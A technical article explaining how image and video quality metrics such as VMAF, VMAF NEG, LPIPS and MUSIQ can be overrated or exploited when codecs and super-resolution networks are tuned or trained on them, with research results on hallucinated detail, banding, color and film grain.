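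Neither neural codec in that study was tuned for VMAF, and *Unified Generative Video Compression with Autoregressive and Bidirectional Video Diffusion* (2026) classes both as distortion-oriented. This makes the test easier for VMAF. Suppose a metric's score is the true quality plus an independent error, both Gaussian with mean 0, and with variances of 1 and 0.25. Its correlation with true quality is $1/\sqrt{1.25}\approx0.89$, about the same as VMAF's. For a codec that wasn't tuned for the metric, the errors average zero. If tuning selects only outputs that score three standard deviations above average, a score of 3.35, their expected quality is $3.35/1.25=2.68$. The metric then overrates them by 0.67 on average, more than its typical error of 0.5. This happens without any change to the metric, because high scores are more likely to contain errors in the codec's favor. Training can increase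 the overrating further by creating pictures with larger errors than any in the original test.

Codecs can also be tuned to a metric without being trained on it. According to *JPEG AI Image Compression Visual Artifacts* (2024), the JPEG AI standard uses seven metrics, including MS-SSIM and VMAF, to evaluate candidate codecs. Choosing designs by those scores could have contributed to the overrating that Jenadeleh and colleagues found, though they suggest instead that the metrics weren't designed for this kind of damage.

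Metrics can also underrate a neural codec. Streaming Learning Center reports that the Deep Render codec needed about 45% fewer bits than a traditional encoder to reach the same quality according to viewers, but only 3% fewer according to VMAF. Its follow-up article, *When Metrics Don't Mislead*, argues that metrics work when neural damage resembles ordinary compression damage and fail when a codec invents detail. This explanation fits Deep Render and the DCVC codecs. But the article also cites the JPEG AI study as evidence that metrics underrate learned compression, although that study found the opposite.

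*FDIM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons and the least favorable to existing metrics. It tested them on 1,299 clips from two traditional and four neural codecs. VMAF's rank correlation with viewers' ratings was 0.86 on the traditional codecs and 0.73 on the neural ones. On a second collection, of high-dynamic-range video, DISTS fell from 0.89 on traditional codecs to 0.68 on neural ones, and LPIPS fell from 0.88 to 0.74. One neural codec in both collections, AlphaVC-P, was trained on LPIPS together with an adversarial loss and squared error, so this comparison comes closer to testing LPIPS on a system that optimizes it. On the first collection, though, LPIPS had a correlation of 0.69 on both groups of codecs. The published results pool AlphaVC-P with codecs trained in other ways, so they can't show how much of any drop comes from training on the metric.

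## Super-resolution: from blurred pictures to invented detail

Super-resolution means enlarging a picture and filling in detail that the small version lacks. In most experiments, researchers shrink a photograph by a factor of four in each direction, have a network enlarge it again, and compare the result with the original. Shrinking turns each block of 16 pixels into roughly one average value, so many sharp pictures can produce the same small one. For example, a block of eight black and eight white pixels has 12,870 possible arrangements, including stripes, checks and random specks, and all of them average to the same mid-gray. The network fills in the detail using the surrounding pixels and what it has learned about photographs, so the fine detail in any sharp output is partly a guess.

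### SRGAN

In *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network*, Ledig, Theis and colleagues (2016) trained the same network design in two ways. SRResNet minimized squared error, which favors blur. SRGAN started from SRResNet's weights and minimized the distance between the output and the original image in the features of an object-recognition network, plus a small adversarial loss from a discriminator.

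They then asked 26 people to rate pictures from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The raters first saw 20 practice photographs, with the originals as examples of a 5 and crude enlargements that simply repeat pixels as examples of a 1. Each person rated 1,128 pictures in random order. These are the averages for the largest test set, which has 100 photographs:

| Version | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Opinion score |
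|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pixels | 25.02 | 0.661 | 1.11 |
| Bicubic interpolation | 25.94 | 0.694 | 1.47 |
| SRResNet | 27.58 | 0.762 | 2.29 |
| SRGAN | 25.16 | 0.669 | 3.56 |
| Original | – | 1 | 4.46 |

On this set, SRGAN had a lower PSNR than bicubic interpolation, a simple formula that blends nearby pixels, yet people rated it more than two points higher. SRResNet had a higher PSNR than SRGAN but a lower opinion score, both here and on two smaller sets. On the set of 14 photographs, SRResNet had a PSNR of 28.49 dB and an opinion score of 2.98, while SRGAN had 26.02 dB and 3.72. On the set of five, SRResNet had 32.05 dB and 3.37, while SRGAN had 29.40 dB and 3.58.

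Most of the improvement seems to come from the discriminator. On the 14 photographs, replacing squared error with a feature distance raised the opinion score only from 2.98 to 3.15. Keeping squared error and adding the discriminator raised it to 3.43.

The raters judged quality, not accuracy, so a false texture could score well if it looked convincing. Ledig and colleagues warned that methods that invent detail might be less suitable for medical images or surveillance. In *An Application of Generative Adversarial Networks for Super Resolution Medical Imaging* (2019), one radiologist rated five sets of images for how well they preserved edges. SRGAN did best overall, despite having some of the lowest PSNR and SSIM scores. But one person's rating is weak evidence that the edges were correct, and a sharp edge in the wrong place could mislead a doctor more than a blurred one.

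### The PIRM contest

Contests that ranked entries by PSNR or SSIM gave teams no reason to enter a network like SRGAN. Blau, Mechrez and colleagues (2018), in *2018 PIRM Challenge on Perceptual Image Super-resolution*, describe a contest that changed the target. It ranked entries by a perceptual index made from two no-reference metrics:

$$\mathrm{PI}=\tfrac12\left((10-\mathrm{Ma})+\mathrm{NIQE}\right)$$

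Ma is a metric designed for super-resolution, and higher scores are better. NIQE measures how far a picture's statistics are from those of natural photographs, so lower scores are better. A picture with a Ma score of 8 and a NIQE score of 4 gets an index of 3, and a lower index is better.

An entry could have gotten an excellent index by ignoring the input and returning unrelated photographs. The organizers therefore set three limits on the root-mean-square pixel error, equivalent to PSNRs of about 26.9, 26.2 and 24.0 dB, and teams competed for the best index within each.

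| Limit on pixel error | Winner | Index | Pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | IPCV | 2.709 | 11.48 |
| 12.5 | TTI | 2.199 | 12.40 |
| 16 | SuperSR | 1.978 | 15.30 |

Twenty-one teams took part. The winners under the two tighter limits used almost all the error they were allowed. Allowing more error helped less and less, as the theorem about accuracy and realism would predict. Under the loosest limit, TTI's entry came within 0.06 of the winner's index with a pixel error of only 13.17.

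As a check on the index, 35 people judged on a four-point scale whether pictures from the ten top entries and two older networks looked real or fake. Across the ten entries, the index had a rank correlation of 0.83 with their ratings. That would result if, for example, six entries were two places out of order and the other four were one place out. The index was good at separating entries under different error limits but less reliable among entries under the same limit, where it was used to pick the winners. Pixel error and SSIM ranked the entries in roughly the reverse order of the human ratings.

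The raters never saw the originals, so this study supports the index as a measure of whether a picture looks natural, but not of whether its details are correct.

### Human judgments of adversarially trained networks

For *PIPAL*, Gu, Cai and colleagues (2020) built a much larger collection and asked people to judge how similar the pictures were to the originals. It contains 250 original patches of 288 by 288 pixels, each in 116 damaged or restored versions, for a total of 29,000 pictures. These include outputs from 19 algorithms that use adversarially trained networks, a type of output missing from earlier collections of rated images.

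Gu and colleagues used the Elo system from chess to turn 1.13 million human choices between pairs of pictures into ratings. Elo predicts choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, rescaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. After each choice, picture $A$'s rating changes by $16(S_A-P_A)$, where $P_A$ is the predicted probability that a person chooses $A$, and $S_A$ is 1 if the person did and 0 otherwise. A picture rated 1500 has a 36% chance of being chosen over one rated 1600, so it gains about 10 points if it is chosen and loses about 6 if it isn't. Researchers can add new pictures later without having people rate the old ones again.

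The next table gives each metric's rank correlation with these ratings, first for networks trained for high PSNR and then for adversarially trained ones.

| Metric | High-PSNR networks | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| SSIM | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet version) | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| DISTS | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| PieAPP | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Ma | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| NIQE | 0.15 | 0.02 |
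| PIRM index | 0.57 | 0.02 |

Every metric got worse, and the PIRM index lost nearly all its ability to rank individual pictures. This is compatible with the contest's correlation of 0.83, which was for averages over whole entries and for ratings of realism. When people compare a picture with its original, a metric that uses only the picture is at a serious disadvantage. The outputs of adversarially trained networks may also be closer to each other in quality, which would lower every correlation.

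Gu and colleagues attribute part of the drop to small misalignments. People barely notice if a blade of grass moves slightly, but most metrics are designed for pictures that line up. Changing how LPIPS shrinks its feature maps, so that small shifts matter less, raised its correlation on these pictures only from 0.49 to 0.51, so misalignment probably isn't the main problem.

PIPAL also shows that, after researchers adopted the PIRM index, a large improvement in the index brought no improvement that people could see. ESRGAN, the SuperSR team's network, had an index of 3.22 on these images, and the later RankSRGAN improved that to 2.56. But people rated ESRGAN at 1534 and RankSRGAN at 1518, a tiny gap that means they would choose ESRGAN about 52% of the time.

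### Scoring and training diffusion networks

Many recent super-resolution networks use diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise, usually in several steps. Developers start with a text-to-image model and adapt it to use the small picture as a guide. These models are very good at producing realistic texture. Researchers often score them with no-reference metrics such as MUSIQ, a neural network trained on opinion scores, and CLIP-IQA, which uses CLIP to compare a picture with descriptions of good and bad photos.

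NTIRE, an annual series of image-restoration contests, now combines such metrics with full-reference ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026*, report two rankings of 31 teams. One uses PSNR and the other uses the same sum of six metrics as the year before:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Score}={}&(1-\text{LPIPS})+(1-\text{DISTS})+\text{CLIP-IQA}\\&+\text{MANIQA}+\frac{\text{MUSIQ}}{100}+\max\left(0,\frac{10-\text{NIQE}}{10}\right)\end{aligned}$$

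Only LPIPS and DISTS compare the output with the original. *The First Challenge on Mobile Real-World Image Super-Resolution at NTIRE 2026* (2026) uses the same sum together with a measure of speed on a phone chip.

The SamsungAICamera team won both rankings, with a PSNR of 33.73 dB and a perceptual score of 4.79. It first trained its model on pixel errors, then added losses based on all six scored metrics and searched for the best loss weights. VEPG, the runner-up on the perceptual score, trained on five of the six metrics and came 25th on PSNR.

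The second-best team by PSNR, at 33.45 dB, used two existing networks without further training. Its perceptual score was 1.02 lower than Samsung's, and the four no-reference metrics account for 0.97 of the difference. CLIP-IQA was 0.49 for this team and 0.97 for Samsung. If all of Samsung's figures come from the same set of pictures, its no-reference scores were much higher with no loss of pixel accuracy. The texture may really have improved, or the network may have learned slight alterations like those that produced misleading no-reference scores in the single-picture attacks. Viewers could have settled which happened, but the contest ranked entries by formula alone.

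The third-placed team, HONORAICamera, used a CLIP-based loss in the contest to raise its CLIP-IQA score, while acknowledging that the loss can introduce false textures and high-frequency artifacts. According to the team, removing it gives more natural textures and better-looking pictures.

A contest is a good way to find out what a published score rewards, because many teams search independently for ways to raise it. During development, the NTIRE server returned each team's scores on eight metrics after every upload. But a contest can't isolate the effect of the score, because teams differ in network design, training data and computing power. Samsung used 2 million pictures of its own, while VEPG adapted a large image generator. Ding and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same network to compare 11 metrics. HONORAICamera made a similar comparison, with and without the CLIP loss,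 but gave no viewer ratings.

In *Augmenting Perceptual Super-Resolution via Image Quality Predictors*, Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues (2025) tested how well no-reference metrics agree with people. On pairs of super-resolved pictures, MUSIQ agreed with the majority 83% of the time, the best of seven metrics. But it did poorly on 1,270 sets of artificially enhanced photographs in which people had found at least one version worse than the original. In 95% of these sets, MUSIQ ranked a worse version above one that people considered about as good as the original. When they trained a network directly on MUSIQ, its pictures developed structured noise that resembled an adversarial attack. Restricting training to a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, removed the noise, apparently because the less flexible network couldn't produce the patterns that MUSIQ wrongly scored highly.

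*FinPercep-RM* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP-IQA and MANIQA as rewards in reinforcement learning. The rewards rose quickly, while the pictures developed local artifacts and an unrealistic "painterly" look. Both metrics give one score for the whole picture, and they gave nearly the same score to an original and a subtly damaged copy.

Their fix is a reward model that also outputs a map of where the defects are. To make training examples, they pasted regions from super-resolved pictures into the originals, so they knew where each defect was. The reward model learns to rank the original above the mixed picture and the mixed picture above the fully super-resolved one. Training against this stricter reward was unstable, so they start with a simple quality score and gradually introduce the defect map. Although the training examples come from comparisons with originals, the finished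 reward model receives only the enlarged picture, so it can learn to recognize typical defects but can't check whether a convincing detail is accurate.

### Plausible detail and true detail

A no-reference judge can't make that check, however much it is trained. Suppose a house number is so small in the input that it is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8, and a network draws a crisp 8. The judge receives the same picture whichever number was on the house, so it must give the same score. If it scores sharp digits higher than blurred ones, it rewards the network for guessing, even though half the guesses are wrong.

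Comparing the output with the low-resolution input helps only a little. *RefReward-SR* (2026) proposes a reward model that also uses this input, so it can rule out details that contradict it. In the example, however, a 3 and an 8 both fit the input, and only the original picture can show which is right. Developers usually have the original during training, but a person zooming in with a phone does not.

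*Hallucination Score* (Ren, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of false detail, including feathers on a stone and a bare hand that appears clothed. Super-resolution networks can also turn a face into a different person's or replace text with unreadable shapes. Ren and colleagues count a difference from the original as a fault only if a person would recognize it as wrong, so slightly different blades of grass don't count.

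*VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026) measured how well existing metrics detect such changes. In the study, 200 people compared 540 outputs from six generative networks with the originals and rated the invented, altered or missing content from 1 (none) to 5 (severe), ignoring sharpness and noise. Each output received about 20 ratings. The rank correlations with these ratings were 0.16 for PSNR, 0.08 for LPIPS, 0.07 for DISTS, 0.17 for CLIP-IQA and −0.01 for MUSIQ. Low correlations are expected for MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA, which don't use the original. LPIPS and DISTS do compare the output with the original, but a changed digit may alter their features less than a harmless change in a large area of grass.

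*Toward Generalized Image Quality Assessment* (2025) introduces A-FINE, a metric that compares a picture with its original but also estimates how natural the picture looks, so it can rate an output above a noisy or blurred original. But its correlation with the ratings of invented detail was also only 0.17, so combining fidelity with naturalness isn't enough by itself.

### Combining quality with fidelity in training

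Ren and colleagues' experiments show that the kind of fidelity matters a great deal. They had GPT-4o, a language model that also processes images, compare each output with the original and the small input and score it from 1 (severe false detail) to 5 (little or none). On 276 pictures that 11 people had also rated, its scores were about as close to the human average as a typical rater's. They then trained SeeSR, a diffusion-based network, on several rewards. DINO, in the table, is a network whose features capture what a picture contains. The DINO rewards measure how similar the output's features are to the original's.

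| Training reward | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ | GPT-4o score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SeeSR as released) | 23.68 | 0.319 | 68.7 | 2.99 |
| Low squared error | 25.94 | 0.453 | 44.0 | 3.65 |
| Low squared error and MUSIQ | 25.63 | 0.435 | 75.0 | 1.61 |
| DINO, last layer | 24.66 | 0.426 | 31.7 | 4.25 |
| DINO, middle layers, and MUSIQ | 23.02 | 0.255 | 70.3 | 3.85 |

Training on squared error and MUSIQ together improved both PSNR and MUSIQ over the released network, but the GPT-4o score fell from 2.99 to 1.61. A developer who checked one fidelity metric and one quality metric would have seen progress on both. A PSNR of 25.6 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 13 levels per pixel, which is large enough to allow plenty of false texture. LPIPS did get worse, so a developer who also checked it would have had some warning.

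With DINO's last layer as the reward, the network had the opposite problem and avoided false detail by blurring, much like plain bicubic enlargement, which scored 4.67 with GPT-4o but only 19.9 on MUSIQ. Combining the middle layers with a small weight on MUSIQ gave the best compromise. GPT-4o is also a learned judge, and no human raters compared these rewards, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

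Ryou and colleagues break the judgment into many small questions. A model that handles images and text lists visible features of the original and writes a question with a short answer about each, such as what a sign says. It then calculates how much seeing a picture $I$ raises the probability of answer $a$ to question $q$:

$$s(I;q,a)=\ell(I;q,a)-\ell(\varnothing;q,a)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's word fragments, and $\varnothing$ means the model is given no picture. If the score is 4 with the original and 1 with the enlargement, the difference of 3 counts as lost or altered content. The model also writes questions about the enlargement and checks their answers against the original, which reveals added content. Each direction alone had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the human ratings, and the two combined reached 0.62. Asking the same model for a rating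 from 1 to 5 reached 0.50.

The full procedure takes 101 seconds per pair of pictures, too slow for training. Ryou and colleagues therefore trained a small network, VHA+, to predict the procedure's result in 17 milliseconds. VHA+'s results had a correlation of 0.66 with human judgments, slightly better than the full procedure's. The researchers then froze VHA+ and used it with MUSIQ to fine-tune a super-resolution network.

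On one set of test photographs, false detail fell by 0.29 as measured by VHA+, but by only 0.07 as measured by the slower, full procedure. On a second set, the drops were 0.33 and 0.04. Most of the apparent gain therefore did not appear in the full procedure's scores. The frozen imitation of VMAF failed in a similar way, but far more severely. PSNR, LPIPS and MUSIQ also improved slightly on both sets, so some of the gain is probably real, but Ryou and colleagues report no human ratings of the fine-tuned network's pictures.

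## Video encoders tuned for VMAF

Video encoders had settings tuned to quality metrics long before VMAF existed. x264, a free encoder for the H.264 format, and x265, its counterpart for H.265, each have one mode for PSNR and another for SSIM. By default, x264 does two things that make video look better but lower its PSNR. It moves bits from busy areas to smooth ones such as skies, where people notice damage more easily. When it compares ways of coding a block, it also favors those that keep the texture about as busy as the original's, even if the pixels don't match. The PSNR mode turns both off. The SSIM mode turns off only the second, because SSIM, like viewers, is more sensitive to errors in smooth areas.

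These modes exist mainly for benchmarks, because an encoder that uses bits to please viewers could score lower on PSNR than a rival that doesn't. But Antsiferova, Yakovenko and colleagues (2021), in *Objective video quality metrics application to video codecs comparisons*, report that SSIM tuning improved both the score and the visual quality in one comparison at Moscow State University. They also suspect that many commercial encoders have hidden settings that raise scores on popular metrics, possibly making the video look worse.

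PSNR and SSIM give their best score to an exact copy, so tuning for them at least moves the output toward the source. VMAF can give an altered copy a higher score than the source itself, so an encoder can raise its score by altering the video before compressing it.

### Why sharpening raises the score

Two of VMAF's parts can credit a copy for having more contrast than the original. One is VIF, which estimates how much of the original's information reaches the viewer. It treats each small window of the copy as the original window multiplied by a gain $g$, plus noise with variance $\sigma_V^2$. The best-fitting values are

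$$g=\frac{\sigma_{CD}}{\sigma_C^2},\qquad \sigma_V^2=\sigma_D^2-g\,\sigma_{CD}$$

where $\sigma_C^2$ and $\sigma_D^2$ are the variances of the original and the copy, and $\sigma_{CD}$ is their covariance. The score at one scale adds up the information in all the windows and divides it by the total for the original:

$$\mathrm{VIF}=\frac{\sum_i\log_2\left(1+\dfrac{g_i^2\,\sigma_{C,i}^2}{\sigma_{V,i}^2+\sigma_N^2}\right)}{\sum_i\log_2\left(1+\dfrac{\sigma_{C,i}^2}{\sigma_N^2}\right)}$$

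Here $\sigma_N^2$ is the variance of the noise in the viewer's own visual system. Suppose it is 2, and a window of grass has a variance of 18. The original then carries $\log_2(1+9)=3.32$ bits. If compression cuts the contrast to 80% of the original without adding noise, 2.76 bits remain, and VIF is 0.83. If a filter multiplies the contrast by 1.5, the formula counts the extra contrast as extra information about the original, so the copy carries 4.41 bits and VIF is 1.33.

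The other part is the detail loss metric, DLM. It breaks each picture into wavelet coefficients, numbers that record the amount of detail at one place, in one direction and at one of four scales. DLM normally counts a coefficient in the copy only up to its value in the original. Li describes an exception for contrast enhancement. If the balance between vertical and horizontal detail, expressed as an angle, stays within one degree of the original's, DLM counts the copy's coefficients in full.

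For example, suppose the original has coefficients of 8 and 6 in the two directions. Multiplying the contrast by 1.5 gives 12 and 9. The angle is still 36.9 degrees, so DLM counts the full 12 and 9 toward the score. If ringing raises only the first coefficient, to 12, the angle drops to 26.6 degrees, and DLM counts only 8 and 6 and treats the remaining 4 as an added impairment. Netflix took DLM from a metric whose second half measured such impairments, but the older VMAF models left that half out.

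Li's scores for one frame show how the parts combine. The first three rows are uncompressed pictures. The last two are AV1 encodes made at the same quality setting with libaom, an open-source encoder. Google had recently added a tune=vmaf mode to libaom, which includes preprocessing.

| Version of the frame | VIF, finest scale | DLM | VMAF, uncapped | NEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 1.000 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
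| Sharpened | 0.762 | 1.069 | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Histogram-equalized | 1.054 | 1.168 | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary AV1 encode | 0.798 | 0.993 | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| AV1 encode with tune=vmaf | 0.705 | 1.038 | 104.8 | 87.7 |

Histogram equalization raised DLM, and it raised VIF at all four scales. Sharpening lowered VIF at every scale because the noise it added outweighed the extra contrast, so the VMAF score rose only because DLM did. Encoding with tune=vmaf likewise lowered VIF at the finest scale compared with the ordinary encode, but it raised DLM above 1, and the VMAF score rose by 9.7 points.

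According to *VMAF explained*, a guide from the video-software company Fora Soft, most viewers notice a difference of about 6 points, so they should easily see the gain from tune=vmaf if it is real. Li's memo doesn't include viewer ratings or file sizes for the two encodes, so we can't tell from it which one uses bits better. It does show that a compressed frame can score 7 points above its uncompressed source.

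### The no-enhancement-gain limit

Netflix's response was NEG, the version of VMAF that gives no credit for enhancement. Some trade articles describe it as a neural network, but it is the same regression with limits on two of its inputs. In VIF, any gain above 1 becomes 1:

$$g_i\leftarrow\min(g_i,\,1)$$

In DLM, a coefficient that qualifies as contrast enhancement is capped at the original's value. In the examples above, the window with stretched contrast now has a VIF of exactly 1 instead of 1.33, and the coefficients of 12 and 9 count as 8 and 6. Li scored another version of the frame, with linearly stretched contrast, both by loading the NEG model and by setting the two limits on the ordinary model. Both methods gave a score of 88.03.

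With these limits, the tune=vmaf encode scores 5.7 points below the ordinary one on NEG instead of 9.7 points above it. Enhanced pictures also score below the original rather than level with it, probably because DLM treats the uncredited contrast as partly hiding the real detail. Scores for ordinary compressed video fall by 1 to 3 points.

Li wanted the change to make codec comparisons fair. A company that sells an encoder can build sharpening into it, and outsiders can't easily separate its effect from that of compression. NEG lets them compare compression alone. It wasn't meant to be a better predictor of what viewers like than standard VMAF, and on one large collection it was slightly worse.

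Antsiferova and colleagues built that collection from 320,294 responses to 789 compressed videos from the university's codec comparisons between 2018 and 2021. Ordinary VMAF had the highest correlation with viewers' choices, followed by NEG, which was about level with MS-SSIM. They recommend ordinary VMAF for comparing versions of one encoder, or when nobody is artificially raising the score, because it is more accurate.

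The evidence conflicts on this point. Li found no difference on the two collections in the memo, and Jenadeleh and colleagues found that NEG did better than ordinary VMAF on JPEG AI pictures. The results may differ because some encoders in the Moscow comparisons sharpened their output and viewers liked it, so NEG scored those encoders too low.

### Altering the video before compression

Preprocessing accounts for most of what libaom gains from tune=vmaf. Deng, Han and Xu described the mode in 2020, and *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* reports their main figures. With preprocessing, libaom needed 37.91% fewer bits for the same VMAF score. Changing only how it chose to code each block saved 4.69%.

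*Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* also reports the Moscow team's own, more systematic attempt to raise the score. Siniukov, Antsiferova and two colleagues collected 618 high-definition videos, including professional footage, amateur clips and computer graphics. They tried many standard filters and searched for the settings of each that gave the highest VMAF, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best settings found so far.

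CLAHE, a local form of histogram equalization, worked best, with a median VMAF gain of 50.2% and a maximum of 218.8%. An uncompressed original already scores close to 100, so gains this large appear only when scores are not capped at 100. The gains still matter with the cap, because a compressed video starts below 100 and has room to rise. After compression with x265 at 2 to 10 megabits per second, the altered videos kept about the same gains, which were generally larger at higher bitrates.

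The researchers then asked 114 people to compare six versions of six videos. They collected 1,584 answers, or about 18 for each pair of versions of a video. The original won 58.3% of its comparisons, which the researchers took to mean that people mostly couldn't tell the versions apart. But an average near one half can also occur when people like some versions and dislike others, and the results for individual filters suggest that this happened.

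People liked a tone-mapping filter best, ahead of the untouched original. Tone mapping compresses the range of brightness so that details in dark and bright areas are both visible. People's least favorite was a combination of sharpening and gamma correction, which changes the brightness of midtones. Yet the two raised VMAF by nearly the same amount, 37.0 and 34.6 points on average, so VMAF would be little help to a developer choosing between them.

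The least popular combination also raised NEG the most, by 5.93% on average and up to 23.6%, with gains above 5% on 15 of 22 videos. NEG blocks only gains beyond the original, so a filter can still raise the score by offsetting contrast lost to compression. This probably explains the result, since the NEG tests included compression. Compression usually weakens contrast, so $g$ falls below 1. If compression would leave 80% of the contrast, strengthening it by a quarter beforehand can bring $g$ back to 1.

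The filter may bring the picture closer to the source by restoring contrast that compression would remove. But it can also produce halos and harsh texture, and NEG may not subtract enough from the score to account for them.

### Fidelity or appeal

The popular tone-mapping filter creates a problem that no change to VMAF's formulas can solve. If people prefer the filtered video to the source, a score above the source's correctly predicts their preference but misstates how faithfully the encoder reproduced the source.

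Netflix has a strong reason to choose fidelity because its catalog is mostly professional films and shows, whose makers decided how sharp and contrasty each scene should look. In an interview on The VideoVerse podcast, Li described preserving that creative intent, including film grain, as a company priority. A director who shot a scene in fog would be unhappy with an encoder that cleared it, even if most viewers preferred the clearer version.

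Amateur video is different because someone who filmed a dim birthday party with a phone probably didn't want it to be dim, so an app that brightens it helps the user. Li accepts this in the memo, which is why NEG began as an option alongside ordinary VMAF. The Moscow researchers suggest using both viewer ratings to measure appeal and full-reference metrics to measure similarity to the source.

Short side-by-side tests are also weak evidence of what viewers would prefer over a whole film. A high-contrast picture often looks better next to a flat one, but it may be tiring after two hours. Neither the memo nor the Moscow study tested that.

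### Training a codec on NEG

In *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026) trained neural image codecs directly on NEG, which gave the optimizer far more freedom than the few settings of a filter. They used a differentiable version of the NEG formula, so they didn't need a proxy network like the one Chen and colleagues trained to imitate VMAF.

They tested three codecs that already worked well and retrained either the encoder or the decoder, leaving the other half fixed. A photo service could improve its encoder this way without changing anyone's phone, and a phone maker could ship a better decoder without re-encoding old pictures. The table gives results for one of the codecs on a standard set of photographs. In the mixed rows, NEG has 80% of the weight, and squared error and MS-SSIM have 10% each.

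| Retrained part | Objective | PSNR (dB) | MS-SSIM | NEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Squared error | 31.60 | 0.970 | 79.6 |
| Decoder | NEG | 13.86 | 0.538 | 85.1 |
| Decoder | Mixed | 31.09 | 0.969 | 81.8 |
| Encoder | Squared error | 31.59 | 0.971 | 79.7 |
| Encoder | NEG | 29.22 | 0.964 | 82.8 |
| Encoder | Mixed | 30.93 | 0.973 | 82.7 |

Training the decoder on NEG alone raised NEG by 5.5 points but ruined the pictures. The drop in PSNR means the typical pixel error grew from about 7 levels to 52. Horizontal lines and ringing covered the images, and the other two codecs produced checkerboard patterns. Li's two limits don't prevent this, because the patterns are added impairments rather than contrast enhancement. The older VMAF models had no separate term for this kind of damage.

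Most of the harm came from the last few layers of the decoder. Fingscheidt and colleagues retrained one block of layers at a time for a single pass through the data. The final block has about 10,000 of the network's millions of weights. In the same codec, retraining only that block cut PSNR from 31.55 to 23.49 dB and raised NEG by 2 points. These layers produce the final pixels, so a small change there can add the same pattern to every picture.

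Retraining the encoder was much safer, because the decoder stayed fixed and had already learned to turn codes into ordinary photographs. Retraining the encoder gained 3.1 points on NEG and lost 2.4 dB. Mixing in the two other metrics kept about 95% of that gain and reduced the loss to 0.7 dB. When the decoder was retrained instead, the mixed objective kept only about 40% of the gain, which suggests that much of the rest came from the patterns.

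The mixture works because the three metrics have different faults. A checkerboard that raises NEG also raises the squared error, so training no longer rewards it. But Fingscheidt and colleagues relied on their own judgment of the pictures instead of a panel of viewers, and they picked the best mixtures by adding up ranks on the same three metrics used in training. The results show that the mixture prevents obvious damage, but not that people would prefer its pictures to those of the original codec.

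### Color

Before 2026, VMAF scores also changed little or not at all in response to several faults that viewers notice. Its standard models did not measure color. Compression formats store brightness in one channel and color in two others, usually with the color at half the resolution in each direction (chroma subsampling). *ColorVideoVDP* (Mantiuk, Hanji and colleagues, 2024) points out that brightness-only metrics can't detect the damage this causes.

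Traditional color-difference formulas such as CIEDE2000 predict how different two colors look, but ignore where the errors are in the picture and how they change over time. A faint green tint over a whole wall and a flickering green patch on a face could get the same average score. Netflix's software package had long offered CIEDE2000 as a separate measurement, but it had no effect on the VMAF score.

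A simpler fix is to run a brightness metric on all three channels and average the results. Antsiferova and colleagues tested different weights and found that VMAF agreed best with viewers when brightness counted 6 to 10 times as much as each color channel. Equal weights did worse. These low color weights suit videos from encoders that treat color sensibly, but they may be too low for an encoder tuned on the averaged score, since it can take bits away from a lightly weighted channel, as in the bit-allocation example. Netflix had been working on the problem with the University of Texas since at least 2020, when Chen, Bampis and colleagues published *Perceptual Video Quality Prediction Emphasizing Chroma Distortions*.

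### Banding

Banding turns a smooth gradient, such as an evening sky, into visible stripes. *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Banding Artifacts on Compressed Videos* (2025) traces it to quantization, the rounding that encoders use to save bits. Suppose a sky brightens from 100 to 108 over 900 pixels, with 100 pixels at each level. If the encoder rounds every value to a multiple of 4, the sky becomes three flat bands at 100, 104 and 108. No pixel is off by more than 2 levels, and the PSNR of this area is about 47 dB, which normally indicates an excellent copy. But a viewer may see two long edges that were not in the original.

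The change barely affects VIF because smooth areas contain so little information by its measure. Suppose a window of sky has a variance of 0.1. With the same eye noise as before, it contributes $\log_2(1+0.05)=0.07$ bits to the total, compared with 3.32 for the window of grass. Losing all the information in the sky window lowers the total about as much as losing 2% of the information in the grass window. Tuning an encoder for such a score therefore favors taking bits from skies, which is the reverse of what x264 does for viewers.

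In October 2021, Netflix released CAMBI, the Contrast Aware Multiscale Banding Index, which detects the edges between bands directly. At each pixel in a smooth area, CAMBI counts how many surrounding pixels have exactly the same value and how many differ from it by the same small step, such as 2 levels. If both counts are high, two flat bands probably meet nearby. Ordinary texture scatters the values over many levels, so no single step gets a high count. CAMBI gives more weight to larger steps and repeats the search on smaller copies of the frame to catch wide bands.

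Earlier viewer tests of banding had mostly served to train and check detectors. *Banding vs. Quality* (2022) instead examined how much banding matters compared with other compression damage. Its viewers rated both kinds of damage on the same scale, using a mix of videos with known banding scores and clips that Netflix had used to develop its 4K model. Such ratings are needed to determine how many VMAF points to deduct for banding.

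CAMBI has had gaps too. At first it measured only the compressed video, so stripes already in the source counted against the encoder. It also counted steps only up to a size limit. Netflix added options for both in December 2021, according to the update notes on its *VMAF* software page. With the default limit, an encoder could in principle lower its banding score by making fewer but larger steps, though other parts of VMAF would probably respond as the steps grew.

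### Film grain

Grain is a harder problem because it is random. Film has grain naturally, and makers of digital productions often add it. In *Film grain synthesis in AV1* (2019), Netflix engineer Andrey Norkin notes that directors may spend a long time choosing it. Grain takes many bits to compress because every frame has a new pattern that the encoder can't predict. AV1 can therefore remove the grain before encoding and have the viewer's device add fresh grain with similar statistics. Fora Soft reports that this saves up to 50% of the bits on very grainy video.

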